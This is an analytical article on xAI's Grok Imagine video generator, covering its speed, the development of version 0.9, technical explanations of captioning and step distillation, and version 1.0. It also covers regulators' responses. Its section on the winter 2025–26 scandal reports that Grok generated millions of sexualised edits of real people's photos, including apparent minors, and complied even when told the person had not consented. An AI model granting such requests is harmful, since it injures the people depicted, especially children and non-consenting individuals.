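Speed was the tool's clearest strength. iPhone in Canada and Tech Dev Notes both reported about 17 seconds per video, Dogra reported less than 30, and Musk labeled one of his clips "Made in 30 secs". Madan put the usual wait with other video tools at one to two minutes. Musk claimed that Grok Imagine made a video in a quarter to half the time major competitors took to make a single image. At 17 seconds per video, those competitors would have needed 34 to 68 seconds per image. Some image generators were that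 slow in 2025, but many were much faster.

xAI did not explain the speed. It may have used step distillation, but small clips alone would have saved a great deal of work. At the same frame rate, a ten-second 720p clip has 3.75 times as many pixels as a six-second clip at 480p. With the same compression it also has 3.75 times as many tokens, and attention needs about 14 times as many comparisons. Musk was open about the priorities. According to Tech Dev Notes, Musk wanted people to judge the beta by the "fastest time to make a fun, shareable video" and not by the perfection of its picture or sound.

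By most other standards, Google's Veo 3 was the better video generator that summer. It made longer clips, could start from text alone and generated dialogue with matching lip movements. Madan ranked Grok Imagine behind Veo 3, OpenAI's Sora and Chinese models such as Wan, and a Mashable review listed by ETCentric called it "no match" for Veo 3 or Sora in its headline. Madan's ranking is a general impression, because he did not show the rivals' results for the same three prompts, but Grok Imagine's lack of dialogue was obvious. Its advantages were speed and, from August, free access, which few image-to-video tools offered at the time.

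## Version 0.9 of October 2025, which made video and sound together

The first Grok Imagine produced sound effects and music but no dialogue. In early October 2025 xAI replaced it with version 0.9, which could make characters talk and sing. Nearly all of what is publicly known about how xAI built version 0.9 comes from Ethan He, who had left the company by the time of his June 2026 interview with Latent Space. He worked on it, so he is well informed but hardly neutral, and xAI has published nothing that outsiders could use to check his account.

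### Three months

Ethan He worked at NVIDIA until July 2025, according to The Org, a site that collects career profiles. He had concluded from Cosmos that video models improve with scale much as language models do. He moved to xAI because he wanted more computing power than he had at NVIDIA. When he arrived, he said, "there were no infra, no data, and no model". A few engineers released version 0.9 three months later.

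Cosmos had taken about a year. Ethan He said this project went faster because he had done it all once before, the team was small and held roughly one meeting a day, and xAI already had very good general systems for handling data and running models. "No infra" must therefore mean that xAI had no infrastructure specifically for video.

The phrase "no data" is harder to understand, because xAI had bought Hotshot in March, and Hotshot had collected 600 million video clips. Ethan He did not mention Hotshot. Perhaps xAI could not use the clips, or perhaps they lacked something the new model needed, such as descriptions of the sound.

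"A few engineers" also leaves out many people. *xAI — Grok Imagine*, a page by a former program manager at the company, describes a vision team of more than 300 people and more than 50 "engineering stakeholders". The manager worked there from August 2024 to January 2026, so these figures may not describe the summer of 2025, and some of the 300 may have worked on other products. The two accounts are still compatible, because a few engineers can write and run the training code while a much larger group prepares examples and judges results.

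The team calculated the deadline as the fewest days the work could take. It considered how fast it could acquire videos, how long a training run would take, how much extra chips would shorten that run, and how long people would need to produce the data that only people could make. Ethan He said that at first he had not thought it could be done.

### Why "first model"?

Ethan He called 0.9 Grok Imagine's first model, although the public had been using version 0.1 since August. The most likely explanation is that xAI built the two separately. In late July, a user compared Grok's videos with Google Gemini's. Musk replied that xAI would train its "heavy duty video model" on 110,000 new Nvidia chips due the next month, NBC News Clone's *xAI teases Grok video generator* reported. xAI was therefore already planning a bigger model before most subscribers had tried the first version.

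A list of releases on the personal page of Hu, a member of xAI's technical staff, fits this explanation. It has entries for Aurora, for image editing with Aurora in February 2025, and then for Imagine 0.9, but none for 0.1. The list may cover only projects that Hu worked on, but in that case other people probably made 0.1, which would also fit.

Ethan He may have meant the first model to generate picture and sound together, since he described it that way in the same answer. Under either reading, it is unclear what 0.1 was, and it could still have been an adapted Hotshot model.

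### Captions for a blind listener

Ethan He would not describe xAI's own recipe, so the details below about captions and training data describe Cosmos or common practice. xAI may have done some of it differently.

A vision-language model, which is similar to a chatbot but accepts pictures or video as input, describes the training clips. It must first learn what a good description is, so for Cosmos, people wrote the early ones. They were told to describe every object, character, interaction and line of dialogue in enough detail that a blind person who heard the text could picture the scene. Hotshot had used its 300,000 handwritten captions in a similar way.

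A model trained on long captions takes short prompts literally. If a user types only "a cat", the model may show a motionless cat on a white background, because a caption for any other scene would have mentioned the background and the movement. Many services therefore have a language model expand the prompt first.

Developers usually leave a small share of the training clips without any caption. Ethan He said that this helps the model to generalize. It also allows a widely used trick, classifier-free guidance. At each denoising step the network makes one prediction with the prompt, v₁, and one without it, v₀. The generator then follows

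v = v₀ + w(v₁ − v₀)

where w is greater than 1. If the two predictions for some value are 0.3 and 0.2, and w is 5, the result is 0.7. The formula exaggerates whatever difference the prompt made, so the output follows the prompt more closely. The price is twice as many predictions.

Training an image model first gives the video model a larger vocabulary. Suppose the word "accordion" appears in one caption in a million. Ten million captioned videos would include it ten times, which is probably too few for the model to learn what an accordion looks like from every side. A billion captioned images would include it a thousand times. The model then only has to learn from video how an accordion moves. Hu's list describes 0.9 as "image & video generation", so xAI apparently released a new image model along with the video model, as one would expect if it had trained the image model first.

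Video data is also expensive to keep. In Ethan He's rough estimate, a billion videos of five megabytes each fill five petabytes, or five million gigabytes, and the compressed latent versions take up about as much again. The podcast's hosts looked up Amazon's prices during the interview. Five petabytes cost about $100,000 a month to store and $230,000 to download once. At those rates ten petabytes would cost $200,000 a month, plus $460,000 for every training run that reads all of it. Five such runs in a month would bring the bill to $2.5 million, close to the "few millions" that Ethan He suggested, and that is before paying for any chips. (xAI has its own data center and may have paid much less.)

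He said training a large video model costs about as much in total as training a medium-sized language model. Cosmos processed tens of trillions of visual tokens, and the engineers had to work hard to keep the chips from sitting idle waiting for data.

### Small bugs

Ethan He discussed how the xAI team worked, but not the recipe. In his view, a project's speed depends mainly on how many iterations it can get through. In each iteration, engineers obtain new data or change the algorithm, train a model (often a small one), and check whether it beats the previous one. A three-month project has room for 45 two-day iterations but only about 13 week-long ones, in which case a few failed ideas can make it fail.

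Most of the gains came from "finding small bugs here and there" in the code that prepares the data and the code that trains the model, he said, rather than from new algorithms. He gave no examples, but a bug of this kind could be a script that cuts every soundtrack a quarter of a second late. Training would run normally and the loss would fall, because the error is the same in every clip and so is easy to learn. The finished model would then put every sound a quarter of a second too early.

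One of the hosts wondered why a small team would be good at this, since more people should find more bugs. Ethan He answered, in effect, that fast iterations expose bugs. AI coding tools were not yet much help in mid-2025. By that December, he found them extremely good, though they sometimes wrote thousands of lines that neither he nor the tool could maintain. Engineers can now prepare an experiment in hours instead of weeks, so he expects computing power to become the limit again.

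### Why sound is hard

Ethan He said he believed that 0.9 was the first model for joint audio and video to be deployed "at a large scale". This is doubtful, because Google's Veo 3 was already generating dialogue with matching lip movements that summer. His claim holds only if Veo 3 had too few users to count, and he gave no figures for either model. His description of 0.9 as a joint model agrees with xAI's, which was "native audio + video generation". With the August version, it had been unclear whether a second model added the sound afterwards.

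One difficulty is that audio includes both speech and music, which are structured differently. Ethan He compared speech to text tokens "with some characteristics". The words come from a limited vocabulary, and the voice, accent and mood can be treated as additions. Music has no such vocabulary. A violinist can slide through every pitch between two notes while the cellos get louder, with no natural place to divide the sound into units. He concluded that a model cannot handle music as discrete tokens the way a language model handles words.

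The hosts objected that speech is full of hesitations and changes of tone, and he conceded that he meant only "largely". His point about music is also too strong, because a compressor with a codebook, like the one in autoregressive image models, can turn any sound into discrete tokens. This loses some detail, though, and listeners may notice the loss sooner in a held note than in a spoken sentence.

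Captions were another problem because most vision-language models could not process audio and so could not describe a soundtrack. Language models that do accept audio can often identify a song but are bad at describing its beat or tone. Ethan He wanted captions from which a deaf person could reconstruct the music, the equivalent of the Cosmos rule for blind listeners. A useful caption might mention a fast waltz on a slightly out-of-tune piano, with a drum that joins when the dancer turns, rather than just "upbeat music". Producing such captions took a great deal of work by both people and models.

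He spent the most time on alignment, because a caption rarely gives the second a door slams. At 24 frames a second, one frame lasts about 42 milliseconds, so a latent position that covers four frames lasts about 167 milliseconds. If the sound of the slam is placed in the wrong position, many viewers will notice.

The network also has to match audio tokens to video tokens, which come at different rates. If the audio compressor produced 50 tokens a second, a six-second clip would have 300 audio tokens but only about 36 video positions, or eight or nine audio tokens for each video position. The 100th audio token would belong with the 12th video position, at the two-second mark. A simple way to match them is to label every token with its time in seconds instead of its place in the list. Ethan He said that the model has to be aware of time and that the solution depends on the model's design, but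 he did not describe xAI's solution.

Generating video and sound together helps most with speech, because the model can adjust the lip movements and the words to each other as it generates them. When a second model adds sound to a finished clip, the words have to fit lip movements that are already fixed.

### From 100 steps to 8

A model that needs 100 denoising steps is too slow for an app whose main attraction is speed. The usual remedy is step distillation, in which the full model, the teacher, generates clips in 100 steps and developers train a copy, the student, to reach the same results in far fewer. Cosmos had eight-step and four-step versions, and a related model for turning one image into another needed only one step.

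A toy example helps explain how the student can do in 8 steps what the teacher could not. In it, the training set contains only two pictures, each a single pixel, one with the value 1 and the other with the value −1. The model starts from a random number such as 0.3. Both pictures are equally likely, so the best guess is their average, 0, and one big step lands on a gray pixel that was never in the training set. With small steps, the number first drifts slightly upwards, which makes the picture with the value 1 more likely and moves the next guess closer to 1. After 100 steps the pixel is at 1. Starting from −0.3, it would have ended at −1.

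The student now has a much easier task, because the teacher has already determined which picture each noisy pixel belongs to. Positive noise leads to 1 and negative noise to −1, and the student can learn to go directly from the noise to those values. Ethan He explained that the teacher's output is simpler to imitate than the internet, because the internet is enormously varied while the teacher is a network of fixed size.

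Developers often add a method from an older type of generator, the GAN (generative adversarial network). A second network, the discriminator, classifies the student's output as real or generated, and the student trains until its output can pass as real. The student no longer has to reproduce one particular picture. It can produce any convincing picture, which is easier. However, it can succeed by making a few kinds of convincing picture repeatedly, so its results may be less varied than the teacher's.

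The total time falls by less than 12.5-fold because other work stays the same. If each step took half a second and the decoder needed three seconds to produce the pixels, the total would fall from 53 seconds to 7, or about 7.6-fold. A student can save more by learning to imitate results that already include classifier-free guidance, because it then needs only one prediction per step instead of two. It makes 8 predictions for a clip, 25 times fewer than the teacher's 200.

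Ethan He never said how many steps version 0.9 used. When the hosts asked why Grok's image generation was so fast, he listed distillation among "a bunch of things". He also credited a talented team that ran the models efficiently, and said Grok skipped the long reasoning that some rivals do before generating an image. This nearly confirms that xAI distilled its models, but he was answering a question about images.

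### The release

Musk announced the upgrade on October 5, 2025, according to The Hans India's *Grok Imagine 0.9 Launched by Elon Musk*. Other sites give October 6, probably because of time zones. LatestLY reported that Musk also urged people to animate their own still photos with it. On October 7, in posts that Startup Recipe (2025) reproduced, xAI promised "massive upgrades from v0.1 in visual quality, motion, audio generation, and more", and cinematic results without editing. Hu's list puts 0.9 in September, which may be when xAI finished or first tested it.

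The demonstrations included people speaking and singing with matching lip movements, fast movement that stayed coherent, and a shift of focus, in which a sharp face in the foreground blurs as something behind it becomes clear. To imitate this shift, a model has to distinguish near parts of the scene from far ones without measuring distance, and retain the face's details in case the focus returns. One clip showed a dragon with synchronized sound. Viewers can check whether the roar starts when the mouth opens, but they can't compare it with a real one.

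Speech was not entirely new, as an X user had written on September 5 that Grok Imagine videos "can now talk" and recommended a speech mode. xAI may have added speech to the old model or let people try part of the new one. Influencer Marketing Hub (2025) quoted this post as an example of a new "voice-first interface" for spoken prompts. This seems to be a misunderstanding, since the post is about videos that talk, and the app had accepted spoken prompts since August.

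xAI wrote that version 0.9 was free on all of its products. This is compatible with Influencer Marketing Hub's report that free users got a daily allowance, while paying subscribers got longer videos, higher quality and more editing options.

xAI's posts did not mention generation time. Influencer Marketing Hub reported 5 seconds for a standard video and under 15 for a high-resolution one. KOCPC's *Grok Imagine v0.9 video generation model is here!* (2025) has the same numbers in almost the same words, so the two are not independent, and Influencer Marketing Hub gave no source. Compared with the 17 seconds that reporters had measured or heard in August, 5 seconds would be more than three times as fast. Distillation could achieve that, but the figure needs better evidence.

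xAI did not give a clip length or resolution either. It presented ten-second videos and 720p as new in version 1.0, so version 0.9 normally made shorter clips, probably still six seconds long, at a lower resolution. The reports of 15-second clips that autumn are hard to reconcile with this. "High-resolution" in the speed claim presumably meant the larger of two settings, both below 720p. xAI did not name prompt following among the improvements.

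### Tests, and Sora 2

There is little independent evidence about version 0.9. The closest the launch coverage comes to comparing it with the old version is a post by an enthusiastic X user, which Influencer Marketing Hub quoted. The user found the hip movement of a generated figure "anatomically correct" and could see the weight shift. This is a useful thing to check, because a walking person's hips move over whichever leg is carrying the weight, and a model that has learned only the general look of walking tends to let the feet slide. But the user was describing a single clip that they had chosen themselves.

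A proper test would give both versions the same still picture and prompt many times, because every run starts from different noise, and then ask people who don't know which version made which clip to pick the better one. Even 20 pairs would give some evidence, because if the versions were equally good, the new one would win 14 or more only about 6 percent of the time. Neither Influencer Marketing Hub nor Startup Recipe did anything like this.

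Most people were interested in how version 0.9 compared with Sora 2, which OpenAI had released on September 30. Sora 2 also generated sound, so native audio did not set Grok Imagine apart. Influencer Marketing Hub contrasted OpenAI's "cinematic realism" with Grok's speed, voice control and connection to X, but it did not show the two models' results for the same prompt. Its judgment is plausible, because xAI had aimed for speed since the summer, but it reflects each company's priorities and does not establish which model made better videos.

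One of the hosts told Ethan He in 2026 that he often recognized generated videos, especially Sora's, by how badly the audio matched. The other host said that the audio in such videos was too clean, as if recorded in a studio. Neither said how well 0.9 had done. OpenAI decided to discontinue Sora in March 2026, and Musk responded that xAI was "doubling down" on video, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI ‘Doubling Down’ on AI Videos After OpenAI Nixes Sora* (2026).

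### Is there an "Aurora engine"?

Many articles state that Grok Imagine's videos come from Aurora, the autoregressive image model of December 2024, or from an "Aurora engine". The earliest known source is a post on X from July 29, 2025, in which the Grok account announced video generation "via our Imagine feature, powered by Aurora". Gülen (2025) reported the post in *Grok video generator is coming, with a “spicy mode”*, and the advertising magazine afaqs! (2025) quoted it as a company announcement.

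It is unclear how much weight the July 29 post deserves. The account has posted both the chatbot's own replies and company statements, such as one in July about removing Grok's antisemitic posts. The July 29 post was wrong, or soon out of date, on other points. It told subscribers to wait for early access in October, but most got the tool in August. It also said the tool would make videos from text prompts, but the first version could only animate still pictures.

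"Powered by Aurora" could still be accurate if Aurora generated the images that the clips started from, regardless of which model animated them.

In October, Influencer Marketing Hub and KOCPC repeated the claim in a different form. They wrote that 0.9 used the "new Aurora engine" and described it as a rendering system optimized for real-time generation. But Aurora was already ten months old, and xAI had described it as a network that predicts tokens. Later versions of the claim are more detailed but no better sourced. MindStudio's *What Is Grok Imagine Video?* (2026) says that Aurora predicts video frames one after another and uses what xAI supposedly calls "Temporal Latent Flow". It also states as fact that xAI trained the model on 110,000 GB200 chips, the number in Musk's plan of July 2025.

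*Grok Imagine Video Text-to-Video*, a page from Atlas Cloud, which resells access to the model, describes Aurora as one autoregressive network for text, image, video and audio tokens, built on Hotshot's technology. It also says that the clip and its sound come out of "a single forward pass". Aurora can hardly be autoregressive and also generate a clip in one pass, since an autoregressive network has to run again for each new token or group of tokens.

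Three posts on the blog of the online shop BASENOR name different models as the basis of Grok Imagine. *Grok Imagine Explained in 4 Points* (2026) gives the engine of version 1.0 as "Aurora-2". *xAI Launches Imagine* (2026) gives it as Aurora together with Flux, the outside model that Aurora had replaced. *Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026), which draws on an announcement by the Grok account, gives Image 2.0 as the basis of the later version 1.5.

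xAI itself has said very little. xAI described Aurora in 2024 as a model for text and images, with no mention of video or sound. Its October 2025 posts about 0.9 did not use the name. xAI's *Grok Imagine API* (2026), the announcement of the video models for developers, does not use it either and gives no architecture. The education company DeepLearning.AI concluded in *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* that xAI had disclosed nothing about the technology behind version 1.0.

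One of the podcast's hosts said that OpenAI's and Google's latest image generators were autoregressive language models with a diffusion part at the end, and that Grok's, judging by Ethan He's description, was not. Ethan He replied, "I cannot comment on that." An engineer bound by a confidentiality agreement would say the same whether the guess was right or wrong, so the reply doesn't show which it was. The host's inference is also weak because Ethan He's description was of Cosmos.

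The interview's description of the team as having "no model" would be odd if 0.9 had grown out of Aurora, which xAI had owned for more than half a year. Ethan He also talked at length about step distillation, which makes sense only for a model that generates at least partly by diffusion.

Speed is another argument against the simplest reading of the claim, that the model produces tokens one at a time. With the same compression as Wan, a six-second 480p clip at 24 frames a second would have about 59,000 tokens. A model producing them one at a time would need to generate nearly 3,500 a second to finish in 17 seconds, and almost 12,000 a second to finish in 5. A distilled diffusion model runs 8 times over the whole clip. However, this does not rule out a hybrid that uses diffusion to generate one group of frames after another, which would fit MindStudio's description of frames in sequence.

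Version 0.9 was probably a new model that used diffusion at least in part, rather than Aurora with video added. xAI could still have reused some of Aurora's training data, its captions or even part of its network.

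## Content limits and the sexualised-image scandal of winter 2025–26

xAI's image tools had looser content rules than their main rivals from the start. Early testers of Aurora got pictures of public figures, copyrighted characters and gore. Grok Imagine went further in August 2025 with its Spicy preset. Reporters tried it on pictures of celebrities, Taylor Swift among them, and some got partly nude clips. The Consumer Federation of America asked for an official investigation that same month.

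Accounts differ on how much nudity Spicy allowed. Launch coverage mentioned partial nudity, but *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, describes full nudity on Grok's website. xAI may have loosened the limit after the launch or never enforced it strictly.

Users made Spicy clips in Grok's app or on its website, and other people saw a clip only if its maker shared it. But on X, Grok posted its pictures publicly.

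### Editing other people's photographs

X users can call up Grok by mentioning its account, @Grok, and the chatbot replies publicly. By late 2025, they could use this to alter a photograph someone else had posted, and the altered version appeared among the replies to the original. AI Forensics reports that requests to undress people this way escalated throughout December.

xAI built a photo-editing feature into X on December 29, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) reports that the feature let users change online pictures of real people with a short written instruction. On December 31 Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top.

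Between that day and January 8, Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) took these numbers from a company that collects posts on X.

The fourteenfold increase followed Musk's posts more closely than the new feature, which was already available for the last two of the nine quieter days. But users take time to adopt a feature, so it is hard to separate the two causes. Neither would have mattered much if Grok had refused the requests. Fortune (2026) reported that Grok apparently began to grant many of them in late December, and AI Forensics found that users needed no tricks to make it comply.

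It is less clear whether Grok Imagine's models made the pictures on X. Fortune traces the problem to the launch of Grok Imagine, while AI Forensics treats @Grok and Grok Imagine as separate tools. Neither identifies the image model behind the @Grok account. xAI would have had good reason to use one model everywhere, but it had adapted Aurora for editing in February 2025 and could have kept using it. There is no such doubt about the more explicit pictures and videos from Grok's own app and website, which AI Forensics attributes to Grok Imagine.

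### How many images?

The Times estimated how many of the images were sexualised, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, published its own estimate on January 22. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) had already analysed an earlier sample for AI Forensics. All three studied what Grok posted on X, not what people made with it in private.

| Estimate | Period | Sample | Method | Result |
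|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | 525,000 images from January 1 to 7 | One AI model found women, another judged whether the image was sexual; people checked a selection | At least 41 percent, or 1.8 million images, showed sexualised women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | 20,000 images, chosen at random | AI-assisted classification, scaled up to 4.6 million images | 65 percent, or about 3 million, were sexualised, including about 23,000 of children |
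| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | 20,000 images requested by 8,500 users | Google's Gemini classified each image; a manual check of 100 confirmed the shares | 53 percent showed people in minimal attire; no estimate of the total |

The two totals are closer than they look because the Times counted only women, while the Center also counted men and children. The Center's figure for women alone was almost two million, according to The Independent.

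The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center counted 12,995 sexualised images in a sample of 20,000. With a random sample of that size, chance alone is unlikely to have shifted the estimate of three million by much more than 30,000 in either direction.

The Center counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. An ordinary picture of someone in a bikini on a beach would count, even if that person had requested it. According to the AFP text on LexisNexis, the Center did not say how many of the images were made without consent.

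In Bouchaud's data, 97.5 percent of the replies that mentioned Grok were to somebody else's post, so people rarely called on Grok under their own posts. The figure covers every kind of request, including plain questions, so it does not measure consent for the pictures. Only 6 percent of the images showed public figures whom Gemini could identify, so most of the people in them were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

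The figures for children are much less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. Allowing only for sampling error, that implies a total of between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. Gemini classified 2 percent of Bouchaud's images as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked those by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young. That is less than a third of the Center's count from a sample of the same size, but the two counts cover different periods and categories, and both rely on ages guessed from appearance.

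Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. This is too strong, because 23,000 is the Center's central estimate, not a minimum, and its category includes swimwear, so some images may not meet a legal definition. Bouchaud's lower rate, applied to 4.6 million images, would still mean about 7,000 pictures.

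Conger and colleagues noted that one of the largest forums for fake images of real people hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023. Grok produced more pictures than that within days, though many were milder than the forum's videos.

Bouchaud found that, besides sexual pictures, Grok had produced Nazi symbols and propaganda for the terrorist group ISIS in response to requests that openly named them.

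### What X and xAI did about it

A post from Grok's account apologised for sexualised images of two young girls. AI Forensics dates the post to December 28. It may have been the chatbot's own reply rather than a company statement.

X's safety team gave the first official response on January 3, writing that it removed illegal material and reminding users that they could lose their accounts and face legal trouble for requesting it. X announced no change to Grok, as Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) pointed out. Musk wrote the same day that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it.

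That reply treats Grok like a photo-editing program, where the user alone is responsible for the result. But X also ran the account that published the images, and xAI could have trained the model to refuse such requests or used filters to block them. AI Forensics similarly argued that the provider of an image generator can act before a picture exists, whereas a platform usually deals with harmful material after someone has posted it.

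On January 8 (January 9 in some reports), X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying users. Conger and colleagues reported that the number of images then fell considerably. AI Forensics found that verified users made 22 percent of the images before the change and nearly all of them afterwards. It objected that X had turned the restriction into a source of income instead of removing the capability.

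On January 14, X went further and announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for paying users, DW reported. X also began to block the generation of such images in places where they are illegal. The next day, the British media regulator Ofcom (2026) called the measures "a welcome development" but kept open the investigation it had just begun.

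The restrictions clearly reduced sexualised images on X. AI Forensics found that the share of images with people in minimal attire fell from about half at the end of December to below 10 percent by January 13 and 14. The drop came slightly too early for the announcement to explain it, so X had probably begun filtering requests before telling the public. Limiting access to paying users may also have changed what people asked for. Conger and colleagues found that the Grok account now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

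The January 14 limits on the Grok account did not extend to Grok's own app and website, where users could still generate sexual content in private. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of it showed people who appeared to be minors, and the organisation reported this to the French authorities. AI Forensics does not describe the conversations as a random sample, so its finding is weak evidence of what most people used Grok for.

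X and xAI did not answer the Times's request for comment. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, had posted on January 6, without mentioning the pictures, that engagement on X was the highest in the platform's history.

### Reuters' tests

Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested the Grok chatbot between January 14 and 16, and again on January 27 and 28. They uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other, asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, and told Grok that the people pictured had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports the results.

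In the first round, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those cases, the reporters had warned that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that the picture would be used to degrade the person. In the second round, Grok produced such images for 29 of 43 requests.

The rate fell from 82 to 67 percent, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if nothing had changed. xAI did not say whether it had changed anything. Grok called a request inappropriate in only seven cases. In other failed attempts it returned an error, no answer or pictures of different people, so the number of failures overstates how often Grok refused.

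Identical or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama produced no images, which means that other companies' systems could already recognise such requests. The reporters did not ask any system for full nudity or sex acts, so the test does not cover the most serious material.

The results do not prove that X broke its promise of January 14, which covered the public Grok account. Reuters found that this account no longer produced sexualised images in the same numbers. The location block is harder to assess, because X did not name the places where it applied. In Britain, sharing an intimate image without consent was already illegal, but creating one became an offence only on February 6.

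xAI answered Reuters' questions with the message "Legacy Media Lies". It did not dispute any particular result.

In June 2026, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had still found explicit generated content on Grok. Hosting such images is a separate failure from generating them, since old images can stay online after a company fixes its model.

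One likely reason for the weak safeguards is a lack of staff. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

### Bans and investigations

Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok by January 12 and restored access within weeks. India's technology ministry ordered X to remove unlawful content, review Grok's design and governance, and report back, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. French authorities widened an earlier investigation of X to include deepfakes, and California's attorney general opened an investigation of xAI on January 14. Vergnolle links to a March report in Le Monde that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. Vergnolle also mentions unproven accusations that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material and left out standard safeguards.

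Ofcom contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later into whether X assessed the risk of illegal images, prevented people from encountering them and removed them quickly. Musk responded by alleging censorship, according to the headline of Belanger (2026), *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*. Ofcom also planned to audit X and Grok on X in February and March, with its researchers using accounts and devices under Ofcom's control (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*).

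The standalone Grok service mostly falls outside Ofcom's powers. Britain's Online Safety Act covers material that users share with each other or find through a search, as Ofcom (2026) explained on February 3. This usually excludes a picture that a chatbot makes for one person. If the picture is pornographic, the service must check users' ages, and Ofcom was considering an investigation of xAI over this requirement. But Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone service. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British privacy law, also opened an investigation of X and xAI on February 3. It covers whether they processed personal data lawfully and built safeguards against harmful manipulated images. xAI released version 1.0 of Grok Imagine while these investigations were under way.

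Ofcom's case was still open, with no provisional decision, when the regulator last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on October 14. Ofcom had found that some accounts without age verification could reach pornography on X under certain conditions. X fixed this fault, which was not directly connected to the reports about Grok. Ofcom then set aside the child-protection part of the case, without reaching a finding, to concentrate on illegal content. It promised another update before the end of the year. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

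The European Commission opened its case on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The investigation covers, among other things, whether X submitted a risk assessment before it deployed Grok's functions on the platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). An official told reporters that X's restrictions had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

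Vergnolle, writing on December 3, treats the case as undecided. According to AI Forensics, X's three annual risk reports discussed generative AI in general but did not assess Grok. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely connected with it. That seems right for the Grok account, which publishes its pictures on X, but is less obvious for Grok's own website and apps, which AI Forensics says the act did not cover in January.

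The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems themselves, can fill part of that gap. Since August 2, 2026, AI-generated pictures and videos have had to carry marks that software can detect, and deepfakes have needed a label, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Such marks help when a fake circulates without its source, but they would have done little for the people in Grok's pictures on X, because those pictures appeared under Grok's name.

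On December 2 the act's ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, took effect. Companies that violate it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* does not mention Grok, and the Commission sent its first questions to Google, Apple and Meta, about such apps on their services. Vergnolle doubts that a new ban is better than enforcing the existing rules. The Commission could act against the images on X under the older law, but the new ban also applies to pictures that a chatbot makes for a single user.

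## The API and version 1.0, January and February 2026

In November 2025, about five weeks after version 0.9, Musk promised 15-second videos and "much improved sound" by the following week. On November 20 a tester posted a 15-second battle scene. IBTimes UK's *Grok Imagine Unveils 15-sec Clips As A Tester Posts Game-Like Scenes* (2025) concluded from the clip that Grok Imagine could now make videos of that length. But the tester had written that everyone else would get HD videos of 6, 10, 12 or 15 seconds "soon", and most users still didn't have them two months later.

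On January 21, 2026, Musk wrote that Grok Imagine could now make ten-second videos, with a better picture and "much better audio". Business Today's *Grok AI to now generate 10 second videos with better audio* (2026) reported that he was reposting a user who had noticed that the rollout was incomplete and that people could not yet choose the duration. xAI opened its video API to developers on January 28. On February 2 it announced Grok Imagine 1.0, which it said "unlocks 10-second videos, 720p resolution, and dramatically better audio". Musk added that version 1.0 was "now in wide release" (Storyboard18, 2026).

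Ten-second clips therefore reached some users 12 days before xAI announced version 1.0. xAI probably tested the new model on some users in January and called it version 1.0 once everyone had it, but the company has not confirmed this.

The limit before January was most likely six seconds, as in the first version. Kocpc (2026) reports that free users were still limited to six seconds when 1.0 came out. Dunya News (2026) gives the old limit as five seconds, which no other report supports. Eight seconds also appears in xAI's own material, but only as the API's default length and the length xAI chose for its speed tests.

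### Is the API model version 1.0?

Most coverage treats the two releases as one model. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* lists the apps and the API as two ways to use Grok Imagine 1.0, and Business Today reported in February that developers could get 1.0 through the API. Neither cites a statement from xAI that the models are the same.

In the API announcement, xAI called Grok Imagine its "most powerful video-audio generative model yet" but gave no version number. Developers access the video model as grok-imagine-video. SpaceXSI's release notes label the matching image model, grok-imagine-image, as 1.0, but don't label the video model that way. *Video Generation*, an xAI guide updated in November 2026, calls the old video model "classic" grok-imagine-video to distinguish it from version 1.5.

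Some indirect evidence suggests that the API model and version 1.0 are the same. They were released five days apart, and both support resolutions up to 720p. According to Storyboard18, xAI also cited the test results of its "API model" when it announced 1.0. It would have been odd to promote the app with an unrelated model's scores.

Still, xAI could have used two variants of one model. The app might run a version with fewer denoising steps because free users want their clips quickly, while developers who pay per second might accept a longer wait. The different length limits don't show whether the models differ, because a company can set different limits on the same model. The app and API models are probably identical or very closely related, but good test results for the API don't guarantee that app users got the same quality.

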